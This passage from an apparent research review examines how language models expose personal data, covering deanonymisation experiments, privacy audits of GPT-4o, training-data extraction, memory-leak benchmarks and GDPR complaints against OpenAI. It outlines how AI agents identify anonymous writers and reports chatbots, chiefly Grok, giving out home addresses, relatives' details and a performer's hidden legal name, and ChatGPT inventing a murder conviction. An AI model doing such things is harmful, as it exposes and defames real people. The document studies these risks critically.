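The person in such a timeline may suffer even if nobody ever states the secret. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

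- every step in the chain is lawful when taken alone;
- the information would not have reached the point of harm if any one step had been missing;
- the chain as a whole breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person.

One example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the old diagnosis. The survivor confides to a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the cancer will return. Later, the same chatbot helps them fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the earlier conversation, then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

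The example is hypothetical, and its first condition is disputable. European data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for incompatible purposes, so a court might find that the chatbot already broke the law by moving information from a private conversation to an insurance form. The example still shows why a test that searches a model's answers for the word "cancer" would miss the harm. A gap in someone's employment and a series of hospital appointments can suggest a serious illness, especially if the dates line up.

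### Identifying anonymous writers

Lermen and colleagues measured how well language models can identify the people behind anonymous accounts. Broadly, the models summarise what an account's posts reveal about its writer, search for people who fit, and decide whether the best candidate is convincing. One experiment used 338 members of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

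The researchers acknowledge that people who link an account to their real name are probably easier to identify than those who try to stay hidden. Their success rate therefore probably overstates how often a cautious writer would be identified. In a smaller test on interview transcripts that were anonymous from the start, the agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers could check the matches only by hand.

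The risk grows quickly as facts accumulate, as in the blog post example. In another experiment, the researchers split each film fan's Reddit posts into two profiles and used models to match the profiles. At a setting where 90 per cent of the proposed matches were correct, the models correctly matched 3.1 per cent of the people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

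Models may also identify people when nobody has asked them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Claude 4.5 linked anonymous material to the right person in 16 of 20 test cases where the task was innocuous. When asked to identify the person, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model's grasp of time. The closest in design split the Reddit histories of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later part and asked models to match them among 10,000 candidates. The models could still link a third of the users when 99 per cent of the proposed matches had to be correct. But the researchers had deleted a year of comments around each split so that the two parts wouldn't discuss the same current events. The models therefore had to rely on lasting traits such as interests and background, and a good sense of dates would have helped little.

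A comparison of reasoning effort is more informative. Lermen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with low and high settings for how much it reasons before answering. When the task was to match professional profiles to Hacker News accounts and 99 per cent of matches had to be correct, the high setting raised the share of people found from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent. It made no clear difference when the requirement was 90 per cent. For the film fans, it helped at both levels. Both runs used the same parameters, so the model had memorised the same things. This is the best available evidence that better reasoning can expose people without additional memorisation. However, it concerns reasoning in general rather than a grasp of time, and longer reasoning may also help a model recall what it has memorised.

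### Larger models and outdated facts

Even if models that score better on dates also leak more, this wouldn't show that a better grasp of time causes the leaks, because model size affects both. In the TimeShift test, the share of events that Gemma placed in the right year rose from 35 to 45 to 55 per cent as its parameters increased from 2 to 9 to 27 billion. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) notes that size also affects memorisation.

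The result would also depend on the choice of test. Fine-tuning teaches chatbots to refuse some personal questions, and it lowered their scores for dating headlines but raised them for lasting facts. The headline test could therefore make temporal skill look like a privacy risk, while the test of lasting facts could make it look protective. Larger models also aren't better at every temporal skill. *MINED* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, reports that one model family's ranking scores fell from 50.3 to 38.9 to 11.4 as model size grew from 3 to 7 to 72 billion parameters.

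A sense of time might even protect people. The European judgments on old news reports rest on the idea that a fact can lose its relevance, and a chatbot that could tell that Oskarby's fine was seventeen years old might decline to mention it. It would need the date of the fine, today's date, and a rule for how old is too old. Models seem unreliable at working out today's date unless they are told it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested how models continue phrases about dated events and found that they mostly chose the past tense, even for events that were still to come. Fine-tuned models did this more than pretrained ones. A company can avoid this problem by putting today's date in the prompt.

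Models also lose track of the period under discussion. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, built about 1.5 million chains of questions in which the first question gives a year and later ones often omit it. For example, a user asks who was prime minister in 2012 and then who was the deputy "at that time". Even when given the correct earlier answers, GPT-4 got only 52 per cent of the final questions right. When the present-day answer differed from the correct one, GPT-4 gave the present-day answer 16 per cent of the time.

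Atri and colleagues describe a paradox in which stronger models drift towards the present more often. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-4 drifted more than several small open models, but it was more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and drifted less.

Whether this drift is good or bad for privacy depends on the person. It helps someone with an old conviction, because the chatbot tends to leave out older facts. For a woman who has moved to escape a violent partner, revealing her current address is dangerous, and a chatbot that gives out only her old address does less harm. A rule like the one in *CALM*, which selects the newest fact when two memories conflict, would suit the first person but not the second. The rule also determines only which fact the chatbot uses, not whether it should answer.

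### An experiment that would decide

To test the warning in *Test of Time*, researchers would have to change a model's skill with time while keeping its size and its knowledge of people the same. *Engram Injection* (2026) provides some of the material for such a test, with 100 invented facts about people's identities, preferences, relationships and experiences, spread over 180 days. For facts that change, it asks the same question before and after the change and checks whether the model favours the answer that was correct at each time. But it studies how well a model keeps its memory up to date, and doesn't compare the privacy risk from models with different temporal skills.

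A decisive experiment could go as follows:

1. Invent several thousand people with dated histories, including addresses and jobs that later change. As in the Hubble experiment, decide at random how often each history appears in the training text, and leave some people out.
2. Train two models of the same size on this text. Give one of them extra practice with coded puzzles about time, and the other the same amount of practice with puzzles that have nothing to do with time.
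3. Check that the first model is better with dates and that the two are equally good at other things.
4. Ask both models when events happened, which facts held in a given year, and who is the subject of a set of unnamed texts.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with new random choices and at several model sizes.

For the questions that rely on memory, the result for each model would be

exposure = share of right answers about people in the text − share of right answers about people left out

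The subtraction removes correct guesses. If the first model's exposure is higher than the second's at every size, the warning is correct. If exposure rises only with size, scale explains the apparent link. Exposure could also fall if models store less of what they can work out for themselves, as Schwarzschild and colleagues suggested. The unnamed texts need a separate count of correct and incorrect identifications, because the prompt for those texts contains the facts and the model's memory matters less.

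The experiment would need about 3,800 questions for each model to detect a rise in right answers from 10 to 12 per cent by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect). With 100 questions, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 25 per cent or more.

As an easier first step, researchers could switch off the temporal heads in an existing model. If the model then recalled fewer dated facts about the invented people but just as many undated ones, the heads would be contributing to exposure. As a control, the researchers should switch off an equal number of other heads. This experiment would test only the model's ability to choose between stored facts. The effect might be small, because switching off the heads lowered scores on year-dependent facts by less than 10 points in all three models that Park and colleagues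 tested.

The experiment should also test whether a better grasp of time can protect people. The researchers could tell both models the current date and instruct them not to mention convictions more than ten years old, then ask about recent and old convictions. If the model with more practice in dates withheld more of the old convictions and still answered questions about the recent ones, its grasp of time would be protecting people. If it refused both kinds of question, it would just be more cautious.

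## Audits and surveys of deployed chatbots

The companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini keep the training text and parameters secret, so outsiders can only send prompts and check the answers. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) did this for ordinary people as well as celebrities. They built LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a website where people can test what a model links to their own name.

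### Turning a claim about a person into a test

LMP2 adapts WikiMem, a method for open models that Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, developed a year earlier. WikiMem covers 243 kinds of fact from Wikidata, including occupation, spouse and criminal convictions, and supplies several sentence templates for each. Staufer calls the sentences canaries, but nobody plants them in training text. To test whether a model links Oskarby to Ellerwick, the method measures the model's penalty on "Maren Oskarby lives in Ellerwick" and adjusts it in two ways:

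score = (penalty with "This person" − penalty with her name) − α × (average of the same difference for similar names)

Suppose the model gives "Ellerwick" a probability of 0.1 per cent after "This person lives in" and 2 per cent after Oskarby's name. The penalty on the name itself is the same for every town, so it can be ignored. The penalty on the town falls from 6.9 to 3.9, a difference of 3.0. If similar names lower it by 2.0 on average and the weight α is 1, the score is 1.0. Subtracting the effect of similar names removes what anyone could infer from the sound of her name. The method then scores wrong towns in the same way and counts the link as learned if the right town ranks first. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, Staufer found that memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with model size.

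Commercial chatbots don't score sentences that a tester supplies, so LMP2 turns each claim into a completion task:

1. Take the true answer from the participant and keep only its first two characters, such as "el".
2. Put them into up to five differently worded sentences, such as "Maren Oskarby lives in el", and tell the model to output only the corrected last word.
3. Repeat this with 20 random two-character fragments.
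4. Discount answers that the model also gives when "Person" replaces the name.
5. Rank the remaining answers, mainly by how often they occur.

Checking one feature with one true answer and five wordings takes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 prompts. LMP2 offers 50 features, so checking all of them for one person would take 5,250 prompts. The tool also reports the model's "confidence", which measures how much its answers converge on one value, whether or not that value is correct.

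Changing a few words in the prompt can change the result. When Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on a Llama model, "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi" produced the Finnish footballer's home town of Mikkeli. With "birth location" instead of "birthplace", Mikkeli ranked much lower. LMP2 also drops WikiMem's comparison with similar names, so it counts a language or nationality that the model only inferred from the name.

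### Famous people and invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse first tested five commercial models and three small open ones on people whose details they could look up. For each feature, they selected 100 famous people with a matching entry in Wikidata. They also invented 100 names by combining first names and surnames from different countries, discarding any that a Google search treated as a misspelling of another name. No training text describes the invented people, so a model's answers about them must come from inference or guesswork.

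Most models' answers converged much more for the famous people than for the invented names. GPT-4o's confidence was typically close to 1 for the famous people and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the invented ones. But models could be confidently wrong. For example, several repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used.

The table gives the average share of each commercial model's selected answers that matched the record, for the features closest to life events.

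| Model | Conviction | Medical condition | Spouse | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Grok-3 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Command A | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored at least 0.83 on celebrities' dates of birth. They did better on birthdays and convictions than on illnesses, which the press presumably reports less often and less precisely.

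The scoring can be too strict or too lenient. It marked "Japan" as wrong for the artist Hokusai because the record names the district of Uraga. It also accepts answers that a separate program rates as similar in meaning to the truth, so a wrong number that resembles the right one may pass. This could explain why Grok-3 scored 0.91 on celebrities' telephone numbers, which is otherwise hard to believe.

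### GPT-4o on 303 ordinary people

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 adults in 19 EU countries to test GPT-4o on themselves. Each participant chose three features, entered the true answers and judged the model's output. Participants rated 45 per cent of its top answers as correct. For 11 of the 50 features, the model was right at least 60 per cent of the time.

Some of these 11 features are not very informative. GPT-4o correctly gave the number of people the participant had killed for seven of the eight people who chose that feature, presumably by answering zero. It got awards received right for two people out of three. The table below gives the more informative results. Its last column is the share of cases in which participants had seen the information online or put it there themselves.

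| Feature | Participants | Top answer correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |

A correct full birth date is good evidence of memorisation, because the date cannot be inferred from a name and a century contains 36,525 dates. Even if LMP2's two-digit fragment reveals the day of the month, about 1,200 dates remain possible. GPT-4o got most celebrities' birth dates right, so it had almost certainly learned them from text about those people.

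Eye colour has only a few common values, so a model can guess it by inferring someone's likely nationality from their name and choosing the most common colour in that country. Staufer and Morehouse doubt that this explains their results, because GPT-4o was also often right about people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

The study's method provides a simpler explanation. The 20 random fragments always contain at least one vowel, so they can't include "bl" or "br". The model therefore received "bl" only if the participant's own answer began with those letters. Few eye colours do, so anyone asked to complete "Her eye colour is bl" would do well too. Researchers could repeat the test without the true fragment to find out how much this cue matters.

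Staufer and Morehouse also point out that GPT-4o was right about 61 per cent of features that participants had seen or put online, and 32 per cent of the others. They take this as a sign that inference doesn't fully explain the model's correct answers. But the features that were most often online include some of the easiest to guess, above all gender. Occupation, which is much harder to guess, was online in 83 per cent of cases, but GPT-4o got it right only 7 per cent of the time. The format of the test can't fully explain this low score, since the model scored 0.61 on celebrities' occupations with the same method.

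Accuracy seems to depend more on names. It was 50 per cent for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28 per cent for those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was slightly lower for people with rare names than for people with common ones, although memorisation would favour rare names because the people who have them should be easier for a model to tell apart.

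The study therefore offers little evidence that GPT-4o had memorised details about ordinary people that a name alone could elicit. Oskarby's birthday would probably have been safe from a stranger who knew only her name. Her fine is harder to judge, because only three participants tested convictions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and larger ones may memorise more. The researchers also gave it no town or employer to narrow down the person, and no web search.

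In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same data that an audit of outputs can establish that a model attaches a claim to a name, but not how the model arrived at it. They argue that outputs may be enough to reveal a model's claims about people, but that holding anyone accountable for those claims also requires evidence from other sources. They recommend that audit tools save the prompts, the model version and the time of each test as evidence.

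### Outdated facts

Many of the features in LMP2 change over time. Grok-3 named Paramount as the employer of the actor and director Ida Lupino. Paramount had employed her earlier in her career, but the test marked the answer wrong because the record listed Warner Bros. A test that marks old facts as errors underestimates how much of a person's history a model can reveal.

Staufer and colleagues note that a person can have several true answers at once, such as two languages or two homes, and others that used to be true. LMP2 lists the model's leading answers with percentages, so a participant may find a former address beside the current one. The list can't show which of them the chatbot would give in a real conversation. The researchers say it remains largely unclear how models distinguish recent facts from outdated ones. They add that disclosure can still be harmful when there are several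 possible answers.

LMP2's prompts contain no dates, but Niwa and colleagues found that a year in the prompt can change which club a model recalls for a footballer. Adding "In 2012" to "Maren Oskarby lives in" would be an easy way to test whether commercial models keep old addresses too.

### Training text recovered from ChatGPT

A model may have memorised personal details that it doesn't reveal when prompted with the person's name. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text from the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI doesn't publish that text, so they confirmed each passage by finding it in a large collection of web pages. They didn't count any passage missing from that collection.

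The researchers also checked a sample of the model's output for personal details, such as names, telephone numbers and email addresses. About 17 per cent of the outputs contained details that the model had memorised. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to behave as an assistant, which had made these details harder to extract but had not removed them.

The details came out more or less at random, so someone curious about Oskarby couldn't have used this method to look her up. LMP2, by contrast, starts from a name and rarely gets anything specific about an ordinary person, but both results can hold for the same model.

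### What people say they want

Before they tested anyone with LMP2, Staufer and Morehouse surveyed a separate group of 155 EU residents. Fewer than 5 per cent thought language models could not answer personal questions about them. Most suspected their own social media posts were a source, and 37 per cent thought a model could guess accurately from patterns. On a scale from 1 to 4, respondents were most concerned about a model producing their telephone number (3.62), residence (3.52) or medical condition (3.40). Sixty per cent wanted to use a tool like LMP2.

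The 303 people who used it mostly avoided these subjects. Fewer than 3 per cent chose their telephone number, and about the same share chose a medical condition. They considered 4 per cent of the outputs privacy violations and 87 per cent not, and were unsure about the rest. Even among correct answers, they considered only 5 per cent to be violations. Yet 72 per cent of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them.

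These answers are less contradictory than they look, because someone can want control over their personal data without feeling wronged by a correct guess about their hair. Participants judged outputs about features they had chosen, often gender or eye colour. When the feature was sexual orientation, they called about 10 per cent of the outputs violations. The question about erasure covered any personal data that a model might generate, and it followed a short explanation of the right to be forgotten. Many people justified their answer by saying that the data belonged to them, and others worried about misuse or mistakes.

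The 87 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how people would react if a chatbot mentioned an illness or an old fine. The sample probably also understates concern, because everyone in it had agreed to send their full name to a model, and people who worry a lot about privacy are less likely to take part in such a study.

In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, which Staufer and Morehouse cite, respondents judged the use of their data mainly by whether they had consented and whether it was anonymous. It made little difference to them whether a hospital or a technology company received it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the transmission principle mattered much more to them than the recipient.

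### The case that memorisation gets too much attention

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong danger. They divide privacy incidents into five types and estimate how much research addresses each, using a sample of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. The examples in the table apply these types to Oskarby.

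| Type of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces training text | A chatbot recites the Courier's report | 48.4% |
| A company exposes stored conversations | A security breach reveals what Oskarby told a chatbot | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes | A chatbot works out her illness from a vague post | 5.8% |
| An assistant passes on material it has access to | Her assistant mentions the hospital in a letter to her landlord | 2.0% |
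| A model gathers scattered public facts | A search agent combines the choir page and the court report | 0.2% |

Some researchers consider verbatim memorisation in pretraining an overrated threat, because models seldom reproduce text that appeared only a few times. They take fine-tuning more seriously, since it uses less text and repeats it more often. Web search doesn't depend on repetition. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research mode found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. People often use pets' names as answers to security questions, so this detail could help a thief take over an account.

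Users forget what they have told a chatbot that saves their conversations, and in voice mode it may repeat a private detail aloud in public. A model can sometimes infer where someone is or what they do for a living from only a photograph or an ordinary post.

Of the papers Mireshghallah and Li counted, 43.6 per cent concern exposed conversations rather than memorisation. The largest category includes work on differential privacy and unlearning, which protect against leaks, as well as demonstrations of leaks. The figures therefore don't show that researchers are fixated on memorisation. They also can't show which incidents do the most harm, because they count papers and not incidents.

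Their ranking of the dangers is still plausible for someone like Oskarby. In the Hubble experiment, a membership test could barely detect text that had appeared only once in the training data. Without web access, GPT-4o gave the correct birth date for about 4 per cent of ordinary participants, but a chatbot that can search the web only has to find the choir's page. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum members could also search the web.

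### Assistants with saved memory

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models use these facts appropriately. The model receives a task that involves a particular recipient, along with stored details about an invented user. Some details are necessary for the task and others are inappropriate. For example, an assistant would need the dates of a user's hospital stay for a letter to her doctor, but should leave them out of a letter to her landlord.

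*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69 per cent for leading models. The rate counts details rather than messages, so it is not the share of messages that contained a leak.

*It Takes Two* (2026) shows how privacy violations accumulate. The researchers gave a small open model a growing number of tasks and measured the share of details that it had wrongly disclosed at least once. This share reached about 26 per cent after 48 tasks, but stayed below 5 per cent when they first trained the model to judge which details suited each context.

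A cumulative rate can look alarming even if leaks are rare in any single task. If a detail had the same independent chance *p* of leaking in each of the 48 tasks, then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁸ = 0.26

which gives a *p* of about 0.6 per cent. Someone who asks an assistant for one letter faces a small risk by this measure. A person who uses it every day for a year is in a different position, and companies design these products for daily use.

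The results also depend on who decides what is inappropriate. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning can make a model less discreet, used GPT-5-nano to sort the details in CIMemories into those to share and those to withhold, prompting it to act as a "privacy-conscious assistant". A stricter or looser instruction would presumably change the violation rate for the same letters. People might also disagree with the sorting, for instance about whether an employer needs to know the reason for an absence.

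These tests support Mireshghallah and Li's claim that saved memory deserves more attention, but they don't show that it is a greater danger than memorisation, because the tasks are so different. In CIMemories, the details are already in the prompt and the model only has to leave some of them out. The person at risk is also the user, who can usually read a letter before sending it. The user loses that safeguard when an agent sends messages by itself. It also doesn't help Oskarby if a friend has told an assistant about her hospital stay, because she can't inspect the friend's saved memories.

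### Where deletion is hardest

The best reply to Mireshghallah and Li is that memorised information is the hardest to remove. Staufer compares a language model with a search engine, which can delete a page from its index. Google receives requests to delist about 47,000 web addresses a month, 84 per cent of them from private individuals. A model has no such index, so anyone who wants to remove Oskarby's fine from it must first establish that the model has stored it. WikiMem was meant to solve this problem.

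Users can view and delete an assistant's saved memories, but deleting them doesn't change the model's parameters. Staufer and Morehouse want companies to make this clear, because people may assume that clearing the memory also clears what the model has learned. Mireshghallah and Li note that Grok users can't withdraw data from models already trained on it.

Stored conversations can be difficult to delete too. In September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations for up to ten years if users had given feedback on them. Once human reviewers had read a Gemini conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. But the companies set these rules themselves and could change them without altering a model.

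The same policies also mean that conversations can end up in a model's parameters. By late 2025, the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all used conversations for training by default, with some exceptions for paying customers. If Oskarby tells a chatbot about her hospital stay and doesn't opt out, a later model could be fine-tuned on what she said, and Mireshghallah and Li consider memorisation a real risk at that stage.

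Web search and saved memory probably cause more disclosures than memorisation of training data does, at least for people who appear on only a few pages. But a company can correct a search index or a list of saved memories in an afternoon, while a memorised fact can remain available as long as the model is in use or, if its weights are public, as long as anyone keeps a copy.

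## Incidents, complaints and legal rulings

Some people have learned what a chatbot links to their names by accident rather than by taking part in an audit, in one case because strangers kept calling. Some of them have told journalists or complained to a data protection authority. Their cases involve products in everyday use, but outsiders usually have only the chatbot's answer as evidence of where the information came from.

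### Telephone numbers and home addresses

In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that AI chatbots were giving out people's phone numbers. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes one person affected, a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

Gemini attached a false claim to a real number. It more probably found the number on a web page, or had learned to associate it with customer service, than invented it. An invented number could belong to somebody, and if half of all valid numbers are in use, about half of invented ones will. But invented details tend to change from one answer to the next, as Kalai's birthday did, so they would be unlikely to send many callers to the same person.

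Guo also reported a phone number that appeared far down in ordinary web search results. The chatbot most likely found it through retrieval, since a chatbot can go through more search results than most people would and so bring up a number that is public in theory but very hard to find in practice. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) notes that Guo's article covered ongoing research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into this use of chatbots.

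Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, then asked five chatbots for Novak's phone number. ChatGPT gave one that Novak had used for many years before moving to Australia, and said it couldn't verify whether the number was still active. It also gave an old home address. Both were in a PDF of a records request that Novak had made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. ChatGPT probably retrieved them from the web, because it was searching at the time. The Hubble experiment also suggests that a model is unlikely to memorise a number from a single obscure document. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a different Matt Novak.

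The other four chatbots refused. Grok did so even when Novak claimed that it was a matter of life and death. Perplexity withheld the number but gave Novak's user name on the messaging app Signal. Gemini correctly named Novak when Novak typed in a number and asked whose it was. That did no harm, because Novak gives this number out freely, but it suggests that a safeguard against requests for a named person's number may not prevent users from identifying a number's owner.

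Grok was much less careful in a test by the news site Futurism. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré describes how reporters gave its free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often adding only the word "address". Ten answers contained the person's current home address, seven an outdated one and four a correct work address. In a dozen other cases, Grok gave details of the wrong people, often as a list of similar names with addresses. It refused outright only once. Many answers included unrequested details, such as telephone numbers and the names and addresses of relatives, and one listed where the person had lived before.

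The current addresses suggest retrieval, because a model's parameters don't change when someone moves house. The lists of people with similar names also suggest it, because they resemble the results on people-search sites. These sites compile addresses and other records from across the web, and in the United States they generally don't break federal privacy law. Dupré suggests that Grok cross-referenced data from these sites with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The addresses were already online, but the sites are cluttered and hard to search, and Grok did the searching for the user.

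ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar simple requests from Futurism. ChatGPT refused in Futurism's test but complied in the other, while Grok did the opposite. Either the companies changed their products between the two tests, or small differences in the request strongly affect the response. In both cases, one refusal is poor evidence that a chatbot will refuse next time.

### A performer's legal name

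Siri Dahl is an adult film performer with more than 400,000 followers on the social network X. In early 2026, someone posted a clip of her there without naming her. Another user asked who she was and tagged Grok, which replied publicly with her stage name, legal name and date of birth. Dahl took her story to the technology news outlet 404 Media, whose reporters point out that anyone who asks for a performer's name would normally want her stage name.

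Dahl had kept her legal name out of public view for more than a decade, partly to protect her family. She also used services that remove personal details from data brokers' sites. After Grok's answer, people set up fake accounts and labelled stolen copies of her videos with her legal name. Others asked Grok where she lived and what car she drove. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1443* and dates it to 19 February 2026.

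A model couldn't plausibly guess a legal name and an exact date of birth, so Grok must have retrieved the details or recalled them from training. 404 Media couldn't establish which, and mentions only unconfirmed reports that Grok's training text included legal documents. The use of removal services doesn't rule out either explanation, because the services might have missed a page that Grok could still find, or removed one only after xAI had collected it for training.

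Only Grok's first answer can help show how it got the name, because once users had repeated the name on X, Grok could have taken it from their posts. The harm also came from a link between two names, each of which could appear in many records without endangering her. A filter that checks names or dates one at a time would not detect that the link was secret.

### A wrong birth date

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, concern false statements. They rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes erase data about themselves.

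noyb filed the first complaint with the Austrian authority in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI told him that it could not prevent this. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company could not say where the data came from or what ChatGPT stored about individual people. It described factual accuracy as "an area of active research".

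ChatGPT most likely fabricated the date, but a wrong date can also come from a web page that contains a mistake or is about someone else. If ChatGPT gave the same wrong date every time, that would suggest the model had learned it somewhere.

The remedy depends on how ChatGPT produced the wrong date. If ChatGPT made it up, the model may contain no wrong date for OpenAI to delete. Adding the correct date to the model would fix the error, but any stranger could then ask for a true personal detail. Someone who values privacy might prefer a chatbot that replies "I don't know."

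### An invented crime with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer, reproduced in the complaint by noyb (2025), described him as a father whose sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court had convicted Holmen of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

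The events in the story never happened, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The complaint also calls the age gap between the two boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. Holmen feared that people would assume the story had some basis in fact, and the true details would make that more likely.

The crime is clearly a fabrication. The true details are harder to explain. ChatGPT might have learned them from text about Holmen, or taken them from something he had told it before. The complaint doesn't say whether ChatGPT had any saved memories of him. It might also have guessed. A model can infer from the name that Holmen is Norwegian, and about 1 Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim. Suppose that 1 father in 40 has exactly three sons, and that the two facts are independent. The chance that an invented story gets both right is then

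1/25 × 1/40 = 1/1,000

The matches are weak evidence that the model had memorised anything about Holmen, because he came to public attention through the answer he got. Coincidence is unlikely for any one person chosen in advance, but if ChatGPT invented family tragedies for 5,000 Norwegian fathers, about five would receive an answer with both details correct, and those five would have the most reason to complain. A better test would have been to ask the same model about him many times and compare the answers with those for similar Norwegian names.

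OpenAI later let ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT then stopped calling Holmen a murderer. Retrieval, which exposed Novak's old address, protected Holmen because ChatGPT could use search results instead of making up an answer. It might not help someone the web has no information about.

noyb argues that the false data may remain inside the system, and that only retraining the whole model would let Holmen be sure it had gone. Yet the complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, which falls short of that standard. It is also unclear what would remain. If the model composed the story on the spot, no document about the murders exists in its training text, unless OpenAI later trained on the conversation itself. Fine-tuning would then have to change how the model answers questions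 about people it knows little about.

### Where the complaints stand

Neither complaint had led to a decision by late 2026. noyb's log of the birth-date case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows how the first complaint moved between authorities. The Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024. OpenAI replied to Schrems's request for his data in June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and by January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had it. The second complaint, the Holmen case, went from Norway to the DPC, which was in charge of it by June 2025. noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

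The move to Ireland follows from a GDPR rule that the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main European establishment. noyb objected to applying the rule to OpenAI, arguing that the company's Dublin office had no real power to make decisions about ChatGPT. An Italian court relied on the same rule to annul the largest penalty, a €15 million fine that Italy's authority had imposed on OpenAI. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the Irish DPC had become the lead authority in February 2024, but the Italian authority finalised its decision only that November. This reasoning concerns which authority could act, so it doesn't clear ChatGPT of any privacy violation.

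Other cases began earlier. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Poland's authority opened an investigation in 2023 after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained about invented details of his life, and that the French authority had received at least five complaints about ChatGPT. In October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 of the group's AI complaints, excluding Holmen's. Six had failed, all of them against Meta, and the other 14 were pending.

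In one complaint that the DPC (2026) treated as settled without a ruling, an AI company searched its training data for the complainant's verified email address and found no match. The company promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The complainant raised no further objection.

A similar answer would do little to reassure Oskarby. The Courier's report and the friend's blog post contain her name but not her email address, so only a search for her name would find them, and it would also return pages about anyone else called Maren Oskarby. A promise about future training would not change the current model.

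### Whether a trained model holds personal data

These complaints raise the question of whether a trained model itself contains personal data, which European authorities have answered differently. If it does, the rights to correction and erasure may extend to the model's parameters rather than covering only the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, takes the second view. Its first argument is that neither the text fragments a model processes, called tokens, nor the relations it learns between them point to a particular person or to something connected with one. For example, software breaks the invented name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how such tokens relate to each other. The authority contrasts this with vehicle identification numbers and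 IP addresses, which the Court of Justice of the European Union has treated as personal data because they do point to a person or to something connected with one.

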